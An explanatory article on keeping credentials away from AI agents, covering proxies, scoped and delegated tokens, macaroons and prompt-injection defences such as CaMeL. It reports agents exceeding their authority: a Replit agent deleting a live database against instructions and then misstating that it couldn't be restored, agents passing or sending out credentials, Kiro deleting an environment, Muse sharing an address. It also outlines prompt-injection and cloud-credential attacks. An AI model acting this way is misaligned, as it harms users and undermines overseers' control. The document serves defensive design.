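Several operating systems use capabilities throughout, including KeyKOS, which Hardy helped build, and the more recent seL4. Others add them to conventional designs. Capsicum lets a program on FreeBSD give up its general access to files and the network and keep only the descriptors it holds. WASI, a standard interface for programs compiled to WebAssembly, gives a program access to files only through directories that someone has opened for it. Some programming languages also use capabilities. Miller's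 thesis presents one called E, and *awesome ocap*, a list of resources on GitHub, includes Pony, Newspeak and Monte.

The idea reached AI safety partly through Miller and people around the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that Eric Drexler and Christine Peterson helped found in 1986. Drexler, best known for nanotechnology, wrote papers with Miller in the late 1980s about software whose parts trade computing resources with one another. In 2017 Peterson, Miller and Allison Duettmann, who later led Foresight, wrote a paper on the risks of cyberattacks, nanotechnology and artificial general intelligence. They favoured decentralised ways of reducing these risks and argued that none of their proposals would work without trustworthy computer security.

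## Keeping credentials out of the sandbox

A company can't turn its bearer tokens into object capabilities, but it can store them outside the sandbox, where the agent's code can't read them. A credential proxy, also outside the sandbox, adds the credential to the agent's requests before they reach the service. LangChain, a company that makes tools for building agents, argues that an agent needs only the effect of a credential.

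The agent no longer has a copy of the secret. How much power it loses depends on which requests the proxy will forward.

### One request, step by step

Anthropic's Managed Agents keeps the credentials for outside tools in a vault, an encrypted store separate from the sandbox. An agent might need these credentials to find a user's page in Notion, an online workspace for notes and documents. Whoever starts a session chooses which vaults it can use.

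1. The model writes a tool call that names the search tool and the words to look for.
2. The harness passes the call to the proxy with a token that identifies the session.
3. The proxy looks up the session's vault, then fetches and decrypts the Notion credential.
4. The proxy attaches the credential and sends the request to Notion.
5. Notion checks the credential and runs the search, and the results go back to the model.

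Neither the sandbox nor the harness receives the Notion credential. The security blogger hi120ki explains in *How Secure Are Claude Managed Agents?* that a vault can hold only one active credential for each tool server. The proxy can therefore pick the right one from the server's address alone.

Anthropic has been less clear about how the service protects tokens for Git, the program that most developers use to track changes to code. In its first account, Anthropic wrote that it uses a repository's token to copy the code into the sandbox and then adds the token to the local Git settings, so that the agent never handles it. Git normally keeps those settings in a text file that any program in the sandbox can read. Anthropic also wrote that no token is reachable from the sandbox, so it may have used a non-standard setup. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026) describes tokens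 for GitHub repositories as stored in the vault with the others, behind the proxy.

### Docker's placeholders

In Docker's sandboxes, the harness runs inside the virtual machine and needs a key to call the model. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes a proxy on the user's computer that intercepts web requests leaving the sandbox. If a request is going to a service with a stored credential, the proxy overwrites the authentication header with that credential. The agent sees only a placeholder such as "proxy-managed". An article on the programming site DZone shows a sandbox whose settings contain the proxy's address but no keys, and the agent's calls to Anthropic still succeed.

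Web traffic is normally encrypted all the way to the service, so the proxy has to decrypt a request before it can change a header. It can do this if the sandbox trusts certificates that the proxy issues. Lens' *Credential Bindings*, the manual page for a similar product, says that the product's certificates are not valid outside the sandbox.

Overwriting the header also helps if an agent finds somebody else's key to a service and puts it there, because the proxy should replace it with the user's own credential. This works only for services with a stored credential, and only if the agent can't send the key in another part of the request.

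Docker also documents cases where the protection is weaker:

- One setting passes the real token from a login into the sandbox.
- If a user logs in from inside the sandbox with an agent that Docker doesn't support for this, the real token stays there.
- An experimental feature replaces a placeholder wherever it appears in a request to an approved address. The secret then stays hidden only if the service never shows callers the text they have sent it.

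For connections that use SSH, a common way to log in to other machines, Docker hides the key more thoroughly. A program on the host holds the private key and signs data on request, so programs in the sandbox can use the key but can't read or copy it. They can still get any data signed, including a change to the code, which will carry the developer's signature even after the session ends.

### What hiding a secret prevents

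An agent that can't read a token can't copy it into a file, a log or a message. Nobody can use the token from another machine, and the agent can't use it after the session ends, as long as the proxy then stops accepting its requests. OpenAI's research agents passed working credentials to one another on their message board in July 2026, which they couldn't have done if only a proxy had held the credentials. In Anthropic's internal exercise in February 2026, a proxy would also have prevented Claude from sending out the employee's cloud credentials, although Claude could still have used them through the proxy during the session.

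Even these benefits depend on what the proxy forwards. Many services let an account create new keys. If the proxy forwards a request for one, the service returns a key that the agent can copy and use later. The agent might also find other credentials in the material it reads, such as a password someone left in a private repository. It can also make lasting changes, such as scheduling a job for the following week.

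People who can message an agent, or other agents that share a folder with it, may also be able to use its access by getting it to make requests for them. Miller and Shapiro's Bob gained authority over a file in the same way.

During the session, hiding the token doesn't prevent any operation that the proxy will forward. In Docker's suggested setup for GitHub, for example, the user can have the proxy fetch the token that the GitHub command-line program already uses on the host. The proxy then adds that token to requests for six GitHub addresses. It matches requests by address, so it adds the same token whether the agent is reading a file or merging a change. By default, every new sandbox can use the stored credential, though the user can restrict it to one sandbox.

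### A proxy that checks the branch

Suppose the company in the invented example moves its agent's token to a proxy, which adds the token to any request to the code host. When the agent asks to merge a change into a repository that deploys automatically, the proxy adds the token and the code host accepts the merge. The token can no longer be stolen from the agent, but the agent can still affect all 12 production services.

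Claude Code on the web, which runs on Anthropic's servers, uses a proxy to control the agent's access to GitHub. According to Anthropic, the Git program in the sandbox logs in to the proxy with a credential of limited scope. The proxy checks this credential and the contents of the request, for example to make sure the agent is pushing (uploading changes) only to the branch configured for the session. It then attaches the real token and sends the request to GitHub. Anthropic says a person can review the branch after the task is finished, before proposing to merge it.

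With a rule like this on every request that changes something, the example agent can write to only one branch. It can't merge, so it can't start the deployment program.

| Where the token is | Can the agent copy it? | Repositories it can read | What it can change directly | Production services it can affect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| in the virtual machine | yes | 40 | 40 repositories | 12 |
| in a proxy without rules | no | 40 | 40 repositories | 12 |
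| in a proxy that limits changes to one branch | no | 40 | one branch | none, unless someone merges a harmful change |
| in a proxy that also limits reading to one repository | no | 1 | one branch | none, unless someone merges a harmful change |

A branch rule doesn't restrict what the agent can read, so the agent in the third row could still copy private code from the other 39 repositories into its own branch, where different people may be able to see it.

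The rule must also cover every route to the same operation. Code hosts usually accept changes through both Git and an API, so a proxy that checks only Git would let the agent merge through the API. Classmethod's *What I learned from using Claude Code on the web* points out that Claude has built-in GitHub tools there, so a user who blocks the push command may not have blocked every push. This concerns the user's own settings, not Anthropic's proxy. The policy in NVIDIA's *Grant GitHub Push Access to a Sandboxed Agent* covers both routes. The proxy lets the agent read through GitHub's API but refuses file writes there and pushes through Git.

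Companies that run Claude Code's cloud sessions on their own machines can't assume the branch check is in place, because Anthropic lets the operator of those machines decide how pushes behave.

### Hidden tokens and narrow tokens

Anthropic chose to put the tokens out of reach of the Managed Agents sandbox instead of leaving them there and limiting what each one permits. It calls limiting the tokens an obvious mitigation, but objects that this "encodes an assumption about what Claude can't do with a limited token" and that Claude keeps getting smarter.

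The objection is stronger for authority than for permission. If a code host limits a token to one branch, it will refuse writes to other branches however capable the token's holder is, barring a flaw in the code host. But the consequences of the permitted writes depend on the holder. The example token gives no direct access to production, so whoever issued it might have assumed production was safe. An agent only has to notice the deployment program to affect production through it, and a more capable model would probably notice more connections of this kind.

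Hiding a token from the agent also relies on an assumption about what Claude can do during the session. It stops an outsider from stealing the token, but the agent can still apply all its intelligence to using the token through the proxy, for every operation the proxy forwards. The branch check in Claude Code on the web relies on a similar assumption, that Claude can't do much harm with one branch.

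Hiding the real token from the agent makes the proxy's rules binding. An agent that holds the token can bypass the proxy if it finds another route to the service, or it can send the token to someone who has one. A narrow token still limits the damage if the proxy fails, as a limited reference does behind a faulty wrapper. So a company has good reason to use a narrow token and also hide it, and Anthropic's argument doesn't count against doing both.

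According to hi120ki, a Managed Agents vault can't reduce what a stored token permits, so the customer has to limit the token when setting up access with the outside service. The customer can also set rules for each tool. In hi120ki's example, an agent may read Notion pages freely, must ask a person before creating one, and may never delete any. With such rules, the company in the invented example could block its agent from using the merge tool. But if a single tool can write to any branch, a rule that only allows or forbids that tool can't confine the agent to one branch.

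### Proxies as confused deputies

Like Hardy's compiler, a proxy applies its own authority to requests that someone else wrote. If the proxy chooses a credential by address alone, the agent never specifies which authority it means to use. Text planted on a web page might cause the agent to send a harmful request to the code host. The proxy would attach the token as usual, because nothing in the request shows where the instruction came from.

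The proxy can also act for the wrong person. hi120ki describes a company where Alice and Bob each store a Notion token in their own vault. Anyone with an Anthropic API key for the company's workspace can use any vault in it, and Anthropic's console warns users of this when they save a credential. Bob can therefore start a session with Alice's vault, and his agent can read and change whatever she can in Notion. Notion's access rules don't prevent this, because the requests carry Alice's valid token.

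The encryption works as intended in this case. The weakness is that a vault's identifier is only a name, and Bob can use it without getting anything from Alice. In an object-capability system, somebody would have to give him a reference to the vault.

Shortly after its launch in April 2026, Managed Agents had no built-in way to prevent this. hi120ki released a program that sits in front of the vaults. It identifies each user through the company's login system, lets them store only their own credentials, and selects their vault whenever they start a session. Only administrators keep access to Anthropic's console.

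Other products limit whose permissions the proxy uses. LangChain says customers of LangSmith, its platform for agents, can either let sandboxed code inherit the permissions of whoever started it or specify the permissions explicitly. Inheriting prevents Bob's trick, but it gives the agent every permission Bob can delegate, which may be far more than the task requires. Lens goes further with Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many machines. The Lens proxy forwards requests under the agent's own name and team, so Kubernetes can apply rules written for that agent.

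### When the cloud supplies the credential

A company may keep every token in a vault and still have a credential within the agent's reach. Programs on a rented cloud machine often need the provider's other services, such as storage or databases. Providers usually run an identity service at a private address that the machine can reach, so that customers don't have to save a key on the machine. When a program sends a request, the service returns temporary credentials for a role, a set of permissions that the customer has attached to the machine. The service generally doesn't distinguish between programs on the machine, so an agent running there can get the credentials too.

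If code in the sandbox can reach that address, it can use all of the role's permissions, even though nobody put a secret in the sandbox. Blocking internet access doesn't necessarily help, since the address is local. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers a mode for its code sandboxes that it describes as having no external network access. Sonrai Security's *Sandboxed to Compromised* stresses the word "external" and shows that this mode isn't enough to protect the role's credentials.

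In September 2026, the security company BeyondTrust published research on these sandboxes, which are part of Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's platform for running agents. Its researcher Sergio Garcia had found two flaws in a helper program that installs software packages. As Mascellino (2026) reports in *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials*, an attacker who could influence the helper's input could run commands in the sandbox and read the temporary credentials of its role. This was possible only if the customer had attached a role. The virtual machine's isolation held, and the possible damage depended on what the role permitted. The attacker's activity could look like normal use in AWS's logs.

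In *A Package Name Was All It Took*, Smith (2026) quotes Garcia as saying, "We didn't need to break into anything." AWS fixed the first flaw in April, but Garcia got around the fix, and AWS released another fix in July. AWS (2026) told customers who couldn't upgrade not to give the helper untrusted or model-written text.

These fixes stop outsiders from running commands through the helper. But the sandbox is meant to run an agent's code, so a misbehaving or hijacked agent wouldn't need the flaw to run commands. If its code can read the role's credentials, the fixes don't reduce the agent's authority. BeyondTrust also recommends attaching no role when the code doesn't need AWS, and otherwise giving the role as few permissions as possible, which does reduce that authority.

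AWS's default roles were broader than that. Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, showed how a full attack chain could make use of the permissions in the roles that AWS's starter toolkit automatically creates for new agents. In October, Zenity Labs published a similar result. *AgentCorruption* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that anyone who could chat with one publicly available agent could obtain its AWS credentials. Those credentials gave access to every AgentCore agent in the same account and region, including their source code and private conversations. They also gave access to the agents' stored keys, so keeping those keys in a vault offered little protection against an attacker who had obtained credentials from inside the sandbox.

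According to Zenity, AWS made the first step of this attack harder in February and narrowed the default role sometime between June and the end of September. AWS doesn't consider the problem a vulnerability. In December, it previewed separate identities for individual agents, according to KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight*.

Suppose the company in the invented example has a proxy that limits its agent to one branch, and then moves the agent's virtual machine to a cloud machine whose role can update the 12 production services. If the agent can reach the identity service, it can get the role's credentials and change all 12 directly, without merging anything or using the proxy. The company could block the service's address from inside the sandbox, but the agent would regain the role's permissions if it got around the block. If the company also replaces the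 role with one that has no permissions, any credentials the agent gets from the identity service will have none either.

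## Scoped tokens and delegated accounts

Many agents work through a person's own accounts to read their email, change code in their name or book their travel. The person has to grant the agent some of their access, usually through OAuth, and that grant determines how much authority the agent starts with. Moving the access token into a proxy that enforces no rules doesn't change that authority.

### From consent to call

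Suppose someone wants an agent to plan a holiday around the meetings in their Google calendar. With OAuth, this takes four steps:

1. The agent's developer sends the user to a Google page with a request for one or more scopes. A scope is a named set of permissions, such as reading calendar events.
2. The user signs in and approves the request. Only Google sees the password.
3. Google gives the developer's server an access token that covers the approved scopes.
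4. The harness attaches the token to each request, and the calendar service returns the events if the token's scopes cover them.

The scope limits the model's authority. If the user approved only read access, Google's servers will reject a request to delete a meeting, whatever the model writes.

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, see calendar access as the easy case, since people already connect other applications to their calendars this way. Buying the flight is harder. If the user puts a card number in the prompt and asks the agent to keep to a budget, only the model's reliability protects the money. South and colleagues propose instead that the user authorise the agent at particular booking services, which store the card securely and can enforce a spending limit.

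### Why scopes are wider than tasks

A service's engineers choose its scopes before anyone gives an agent a task, so the scopes tend to cover whole kinds of data or action. *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a Decentralized Identity Foundation (DIF) draft by Bucci, Caballero and colleagues, gives the example of an agent that pays bills the day before they are due. The agent needs permission to move the user's money, and could use the same permission to put that money into a risky investment.

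Services can offer more specific permissions than fixed scopes. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a 2026 post from the US standards institute, points to an OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests, in which the request describes in detail what the user is approving. A bank that supports it could let the agent make one payment of a stated amount to a named company. But whoever requests the permission has to know those details at the time.

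An ordinary program's code spells out its steps, but an agent works them out as it goes. The least access it needs therefore keeps changing, and often nobody knows it in advance. Deville's *Authorising Autonomous Agents at Scale* describes an agent that books a rental car to match a flight, then has to cancel the car when the flight becomes unavailable. The booking didn't exist when the user set up the agent, so the user could only have granted the right to cancel any booking, which is too broad. Deville proposes that the rental company issue a new credential with each booking. The credential for booking CAR-123 would allow only the agent that made the booking to cancel it, and only until the pickup time. This resembles Miller's rule of creation, under which a program that creates an object holds the first reference to it.

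Users also widen access to avoid interruptions, a pattern Bucci and colleagues call authority creep. A cautious user starts with few permissions, tires of approving each request for more, and eventually grants a lot of access at once.

### What the service sees

An agent's request often looks like its user's. In Deville's example, GitHub records an action by "alice@company.com", with no way to know which of Alice's agents performed it. If 100 employees each use three AI products, and each product starts ten agents a day per employee, the company has 3,000 agents a day acting under 100 names. Revoking one token may stop several of them, including some that did nothing wrong.

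OAuth issues each token to a registered application, so a service can usually identify the product a request came through, but not which agent within that product sent it or whether a person asked for the action. If the user gives the agent a password, the service may not detect that software is involved. According to NIST, people now commonly share personal and work passwords with agents. An agent that runs under its user's local account on a laptop can also appear to be the user.

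South and colleagues imagine a doctor's AI assistant logging in to a patient portal with ordinary credentials. The portal treats it as a doctor and shows it everything, including a specialist's video. The assistant can only read text, so it bases its diagnosis on the written notes and adds a standard caveat, which the doctor overlooks. If the credentials had identified the assistant and its limits, the portal could have prompted a person to review the video.

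If services refuse agents that identify themselves, developers and users will also be tempted to make their agents look like people. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* reports that Amazon blocked shopping attempts by Muse, Meta's personal agent, arguing that it had failed to identify itself properly. Amazon was also working to block agents from Google and OpenAI.

### Impersonation, agent identity and tokens with two names

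Bucci and colleagues use the example of a nightclub that admits anyone who knows a member's secret code to distinguish delegation from impersonation. A member who tells a friend the code can't later exclude the friend without changing it, and the club can't tell which of them came in. With real delegation, the friend's access could be revoked separately, and the club would know who had used it.

*AI Identity* (2026) argues that agents using unmodified OAuth end up either impersonating the user by reusing the user's token or holding broad, permanent keys. The two main alternatives are for a company to give the agent its own account or for a service to accept a token that names both the user and the agent.

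| | Who the service sees | Can the user cut off just this agent? | Whose permissions apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation | the user | not without cutting off everything that shares the credential | the user's |
| Separate agent identity | the agent | yes | the agent's |
| Token naming both | the user and the agent | yes | can be limited to what both are allowed to do |

A separate identity works well for an agent with one fixed job, but less well for one that serves many people, because that agent's account needs access to everything any of them might ask for. If Bob asks the agent for a document that Alice may read but he may not, the agent can fetch it with its own permissions. The agent is then a confused deputy, and the document service can't prevent this because the request it receives doesn't identify Bob.

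A token that names both the user and the agent gives a service enough information to refuse a request. Token exchange, an OAuth extension, already has fields for the subject, on whose behalf a request is made, and the actor, who makes it. South and colleagues propose a fuller delegation credential that includes the agent's identity and properties, its permissions and their limits, information about the user, and a cryptographic signature. It would let a service verify that it is dealing with an AI agent acting for a specific person who has permitted the action. An assistant could hold separate credentials for work and personal tasks, so a service could reject an attempt to use work documents in a personal form.

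Suppose the developer in the invented example can write to 40 repositories, while the company's rules let coding agents write only to branches assigned to them. If the code host allows only what both the developer and the agent may do, a token naming both lets the agent write only to its one assigned branch. If a colleague without access to that repository starts the same agent, the agent can't write there either. But if the code host just records both names and applies the developer's permissions, the agent still has authority over 40 repositories and 12 production services, although having the agent's name on record helps an investigator afterwards.

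DIF's publications differ somewhat on how useful an agent's identity is. Deville quotes members of its working group who say that every agent needs one. Bucci and colleagues are more doubtful. They argue that an agent that exists for seconds can't be held responsible for what it did, and that someone whose car has been hit doesn't care about the other car's serial number. Authentication also depends on secrets, and nobody knows whether a language model will reveal them if asked cleverly enough. They consider an idea from Alan Karp, the report's editor, that is close to a credential proxy with rules, in which an ordinary program holds all the secrets and uses them on the agent's behalf.

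The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) proposes giving each agent a short-lived identity tied to evidence, such as a signature of its current code and model, and checking that evidence at every critical operation. This would help a service notice that someone had altered the agent, but it wouldn't detect a planted instruction, which changes what the agent does without changing its code or model.

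### MCP and NIST

South and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that the Model Context Protocol (MCP) let models and tools communicate but lacked broader identity management. MCP added authorization rules two months later. The November 2025 version uses OAuth for tool servers that agents contact over the web. An agent's software must specify which server it wants a token for, and that server must reject tokens issued for any other. To call another service, the server must use a separate token and may not forward the one it received.

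These rules stop a malicious tool server from reusing a user's token elsewhere, and they remove one way to turn a legitimate server into a confused deputy. Each server's developers still choose the scopes, which may be broad. Authorization is also optional under MCP, and servers on the user's own machine take credentials from their environment instead. Bucci and colleagues add that an MCP server in front of an older service can't practically create an account for every agent that runs for only a few seconds, so it will probably rely on the user's identity.

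NIST plans to build a demonstration and write a practice guide for companies, and is still collecting comments. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) asked the public how to tie an agent's identity to a person's, and how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict what the agent will need to do. The request drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The project begins with agents inside companies and excludes agents from untrusted sources, so its first results may not help a shop decide whether to trust a stranger's shopping agent.

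NIST's August post says most of the necessary standards already exist. Companies can issue tokens that work only for a particular service, and can bind a token to a key using Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession. The program holding the token signs each request with a private key, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it. Like a proxy without rules, binding the token doesn't reduce the agent's own authority.

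### Rights that shrink along a chain

Agents increasingly start other agents, which may need some of the first agent's access. Bucci and colleagues describe a chain in which Alice delegates to Bob, Bob to Carol and Carol to Dave. Each person passes on some or all of the rights they received, and can later revoke what they passed on. When Dave makes a request, the service checks every link. If he misuses his access, Alice knows to hold Bob responsible without needing to know who Dave is. Bob can then trace the problem to Carol, who can trace it to Dave.

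The rule that makes this safe is attenuation. If R₀ is the set of requests that Alice can make, and R₁, R₂ and R₃ are the sets for Bob, Carol and Dave, then

R₃ ⊆ R₂ ⊆ R₁ ⊆ R₀.

Bucci and colleagues call outright bans on delegation counterproductive. If Bob can't give Carol part of his access, he can share his password, which probably opens more than she needs, or forward her requests as his own. In both cases, the records no longer show who was responsible.

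*AI Identity* finds no production-ready standard that lets every service along such a chain trace a request back to the person who started it. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025) proposes one way to represent and check delegation chains within the existing OAuth system. A simpler construction has existed for years for attenuation alone.

#### How a macaroon works

Birgisson and colleagues introduced macaroons in 2014. A macaroon is a token that any holder can restrict further without contacting the service that issued it. It relies on a keyed hash, a function that turns a key and a message into a short string. Nobody can feasibly produce the right string without the key, or recover the key from the string.

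The service has a secret root key, K. It chooses an identifier, id, that records what the token permits, and calculates a signature:

s₀ = H(K, id).

To add a restriction c₁, the holder uses the current signature as the key for the next hash:

s₁ = H(s₀, c₁).

In general, sₙ = H(sₙ₋₁, cₙ). The new token contains the identifier, all the restrictions in order and only the latest signature. When someone presents the token, the service recalculates the signature, starting from K. It accepts the request only if the two signatures match and the request satisfies every restriction.

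Suppose the code host in the example issues a macaroon for the company's 40 repositories. The company restricts it to the repository with the bug. The harness then restricts it to one branch and gives the macaroon to the coding agent. The agent starts a helper to look for similar bugs and makes the helper's copy read-only.

| Step | Restriction added | Signature | What the token permits | Production services within its reach |
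|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issued by the code host | none | s₀ = H(K, id) | reading and writing 40 repositories | 12 |
| 1. Company | c₁: only the repository with the bug | s₁ = H(s₀, c₁) | reading and writing one repository | at most one |
| 2. Harness | c₂: only the assigned branch | s₂ = H(s₁, c₂) | reading and writing one branch | none |
| 3. Agent | c₃: only reading | s₃ = H(s₂, c₃) | reading one branch | none |

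If the helper deletes c₃ and presents the rest with s₃, the code host will calculate s₂, find that it doesn't match s₃, and refuse the request. To remove the restriction, the helper would need s₂, which it can't recover from s₃. It can add a fourth restriction, such as "only the payroll repository", but the code host would then refuse every request, because none can concern both repositories at once. Adding a restriction never permits a request that was previously forbidden.

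The construction doesn't stop anyone from handing over a broader token. If the agent gave the helper its own copy, with s₂, the helper could write to the branch. A macaroon is still a bearer token, so Boebert's objection applies to it. It also doesn't show who added each restriction unless the restrictions include names. Signed certificates can record the whole chain and tie each link to a particular holder's key, but Bucci and colleagues note that creating and checking them takes more computing power.

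The helper may also have more authority than its token suggests. If the agent copies whatever repair the helper recommends into the branch, the helper can in effect write there. Attenuation limits the permissions passed along the chain, but a helper can still influence the agent that delegated to it.

Separate delegation chains can also create risks when combined. Deville describes what a DIF working-group member calls the patchwork problem, in which an agent gets read access from one source and write access from another. Each grant may be harmless alone, but together they could let the agent copy private salary data to a public page. A service that checks each chain separately will find both valid.

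### Damage with valid credentials

In July 2025, a coding agent on Replit, a platform for building and running software, deleted the live database of investor Jason Lemkin's project. Fortune reported that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Lemkin had told the agent to make no changes without his permission. The agent also told him, incorrectly, that he couldn't restore the data.

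The agent could delete the records without breaking out of anything because Replit had given it access to the live database. Only Lemkin's instruction prohibited the deletion. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said such a deletion should never have been possible and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. That change removes authority over the live database from an agent working on the development copy, which a more strongly worded instruction would not have done.

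The second case is disputed. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that an AWS service had been interrupted for 13 hours the previous December after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes. Kiro reportedly decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. Amazon replied that the cause was user error in the form of misconfigured access controls, and that this could have happened with any developer tool. It said the interruption was limited to one region of Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending.

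The two accounts differ about how much to blame the AI, but in both, the agent had enough access to take down the service. Amazon said the engineer had broader permissions than expected. If so, Kiro inherited permissions granted by mistake, which might have caused no harm if only the engineer had used them. Amazon later required a second person to review access to production systems.

Narrower scopes would probably have prevented both incidents, because neither task seems to have required the power to delete a live system. They would have helped less in a case TechSpot reports, in which Muse gave a user's home address to someone on Facebook Marketplace and invited that person over, without the user's permission. An agent that arranges sales has to message strangers, and sometimes it needs to give them an address. A scope can allow or forbid sending messages, but it can't easily block only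 the ones the user wouldn't want.

### Personal agents and the cost of narrowing access

Personal agents are useful largely because they have access to so much. OpenAI's agents, called dots, each have their own cloud computer and browser, and TechSpot reports that they can connect to more than 4,000 apps. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives examples of what dots do unprompted, such as noticing an unexpected increase in an internet bill or a $300 price drop on a television the user bought a few weeks earlier. 9to5Mac reports that ChatGPT users can also connect several Google accounts, so that one conversation draws on both personal and work email. Combining accounts this way makes the patchwork problem more likely.

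Since 2 December 2026, dots have also been able to sign in to websites with saved passwords. According to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), the user approves the login, and if the password is in 1Password, a password manager, the model doesn't see it. The dot then stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the browser's cookies. Such a login normally has no scopes, so the site will generally let the dot do whatever the signed-in user can do. Any narrower limit has to come from OpenAI or from the dot's own conduct.

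TechSpot reports that OpenAI gives dots only read-only tools when they do research nobody has asked for, so they can't send messages, change connected apps or control a browser. Follow-up actions go through separate checks, purchases need approval, and users have to change passwords themselves. The read-only rule removes the dot's authority to act when the user is least likely to be watching. The dot can still read widely, which is how it notices the bill.

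Suppose a user wants a dot to keep their internet bill down. They could choose among three levels of access:

| What the dot can access | What the user gains | What a hijacked dot could do |
|---|---|---|
| only bills that the user forwards | a warning about increases in those bills | misread or leak those bills |
| all of the user's email, read-only | warnings the user didn't ask for, about any bill or purchase | leak anything in the mailbox, if it has a way to send data out |
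| email it can also send, and a login to the internet provider | a dot that can negotiate and change the plan | write to anyone as the user, or cancel the service |

The first level is much safer, but the user has to remember to forward each bill, and the dot won't notice the cheaper television. At the second level, read-only access may let the dot do more than read. Many websites let people reset a password through an emailed link, so a dot that can read the mailbox and also use a browser could have authority over accounts the user never connected. Read-only tools prevent this during background research because they don't include the browser.

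Finer permissions could let the user keep more of the benefit. An email service could offer access only to messages from the internet provider, and the provider could let the dot switch to a cheaper plan but not cancel the service. Both companies would have to build those options, and the user would have to set them up for every bill and shop. NIST expects people to keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is also easy to use.

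## Capability systems built for language-model agents

An agent can do serious harm through a series of actions that its owner has individually permitted. In 2025, researchers at Aim Security reported a flaw of this kind, called EchoLeak, in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that an attacker could have used it to extract sensitive information from a user's connected Microsoft 365 services without the user clicking on anything. The flaw scored 9.3 out of 10 for severity. Microsoft fixed it and said that nobody had exploited it in the wild.

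The attacker would not have needed a stolen password, because Copilot already had access to the user's data. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, pointed out that Copilot combined this access with exposure to an attacker's text and a way to send data out. He named this combination in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). If an agent has all three, anyone who can put text in front of it may be able to get the owner's private data through prompt injection.

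A list of allowed tools doesn't show whether an agent has this combination. Willison describes a GitHub tool server that could read public bug reports (which anyone can write), read private repositories, and publish proposed changes. This server had the whole trifecta but would be a single entry on a list of approved tools. The powers may also be spread over several tools, as in the patchwork problem that Deville describes. With n tools there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs to consider, or 55 pairs for 11 tools, and the trifecta can involve three tools.

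OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take there. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) separates four questions, of which a tool list covers only the first: which actions the model can see, which operations it may perform on which resources, which data may go to which recipients, and what records explain what happened.

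### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the trifecta into a design rule. Until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of three properties within a session:

- it processes untrustworthy inputs
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change things or communicate externally

An agent that needs all three properties should act only under supervision, such as a person approving its actions. The third property is broader than Willison's because it covers deleting a file as well as leaking one.

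Meta's example is an email assistant that a spam message tries to hijack. The developer could block the attack by letting the assistant read only email from trusted senders, running it in a test environment with no real data, or having a person check each draft to an unfamiliar recipient. An agent can also change properties partway through, for example by browsing the web first and then losing its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

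The rule is easy to apply because each property is either present or absent, but for the same reason it reflects little of how much authority an agent has. One of Meta's examples is an internal coding agent that can change production systems, provided that a filter keeps out text by untrusted authors. The invented coding agent would also satisfy the rule if it read only its colleagues' code, even though it could still change 40 repositories and 12 production services. Meta lists excessive privileges and agents' own mistakes among the problems that the rule doesn't solve.

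### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, makes a separate decision about each tool call and the data in it. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, wrote that he had seen "alarmingly little progress" on the problem until then. CaMeL builds on the two-model design in Willison's *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023). Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

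1. A planning model reads the user's request but no emails, documents or web pages. It writes a plan in the form of a short program, using a restricted version of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan and makes the tool calls.
3. When the plan needs a fact from untrusted text, the interpreter gives the text to a second model that has no tools. This model returns a value of the kind the plan asked for, such as an email address.
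4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and with the people who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy examines the tool, its inputs and their labels, and allows or refuses the call. Developers write these policies as short Python functions.

According to TechSpot, CaMeL's interpreter can ask the user to confirm a doubtful action instead of blocking it. The labels that CaMeL calls "capabilities" are records attached to data, unlike capabilities in the object-capability model, which are references that grant power.

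A planted instruction can't add a step to the plan, because the planning model never reads it. It can still change a value that the plan uses, so Willison's two models also need the labels.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to find Bob's email address in the team's chat channel and email him that the meeting is at 3pm. An attacker has posted a message there that gives the attacker's own address as Bob's. (Nikolaou and colleagues use a similar plan.)

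| Step in the plan | Value | Source on the label |
|---|---|---|
| Read the channel | the team's messages | other people |
| Ask the second model for Bob's address | the attacker's address | other people |
| Write the text of the email | "Meeting at 3pm" | the user |
| Send the email | refused | the recipient came from other people |

The plan and the text are exactly what the user asked for. Without labels, the assistant would have sent the email to the attacker. A policy that allows only recipients from a trusted source blocks the call.

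It would also refuse if the address in the channel were really Bob's, because the label records where a value came from, not whether it is correct. The user could then type the address or confirm the email, or the developer could mark the company's staff directory as a trusted source and have the assistant look Bob up there.

The other label protects the contents. If the email included notes that only Alice and Bob may read, a policy could refuse to send it to Carol even when the user had typed her address. A policy that makes both checks would allow an email with text t to recipient r only if

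r came from a trusted source, and r ∈ readers(t),

where readers(t) is the set of people who may read the text.

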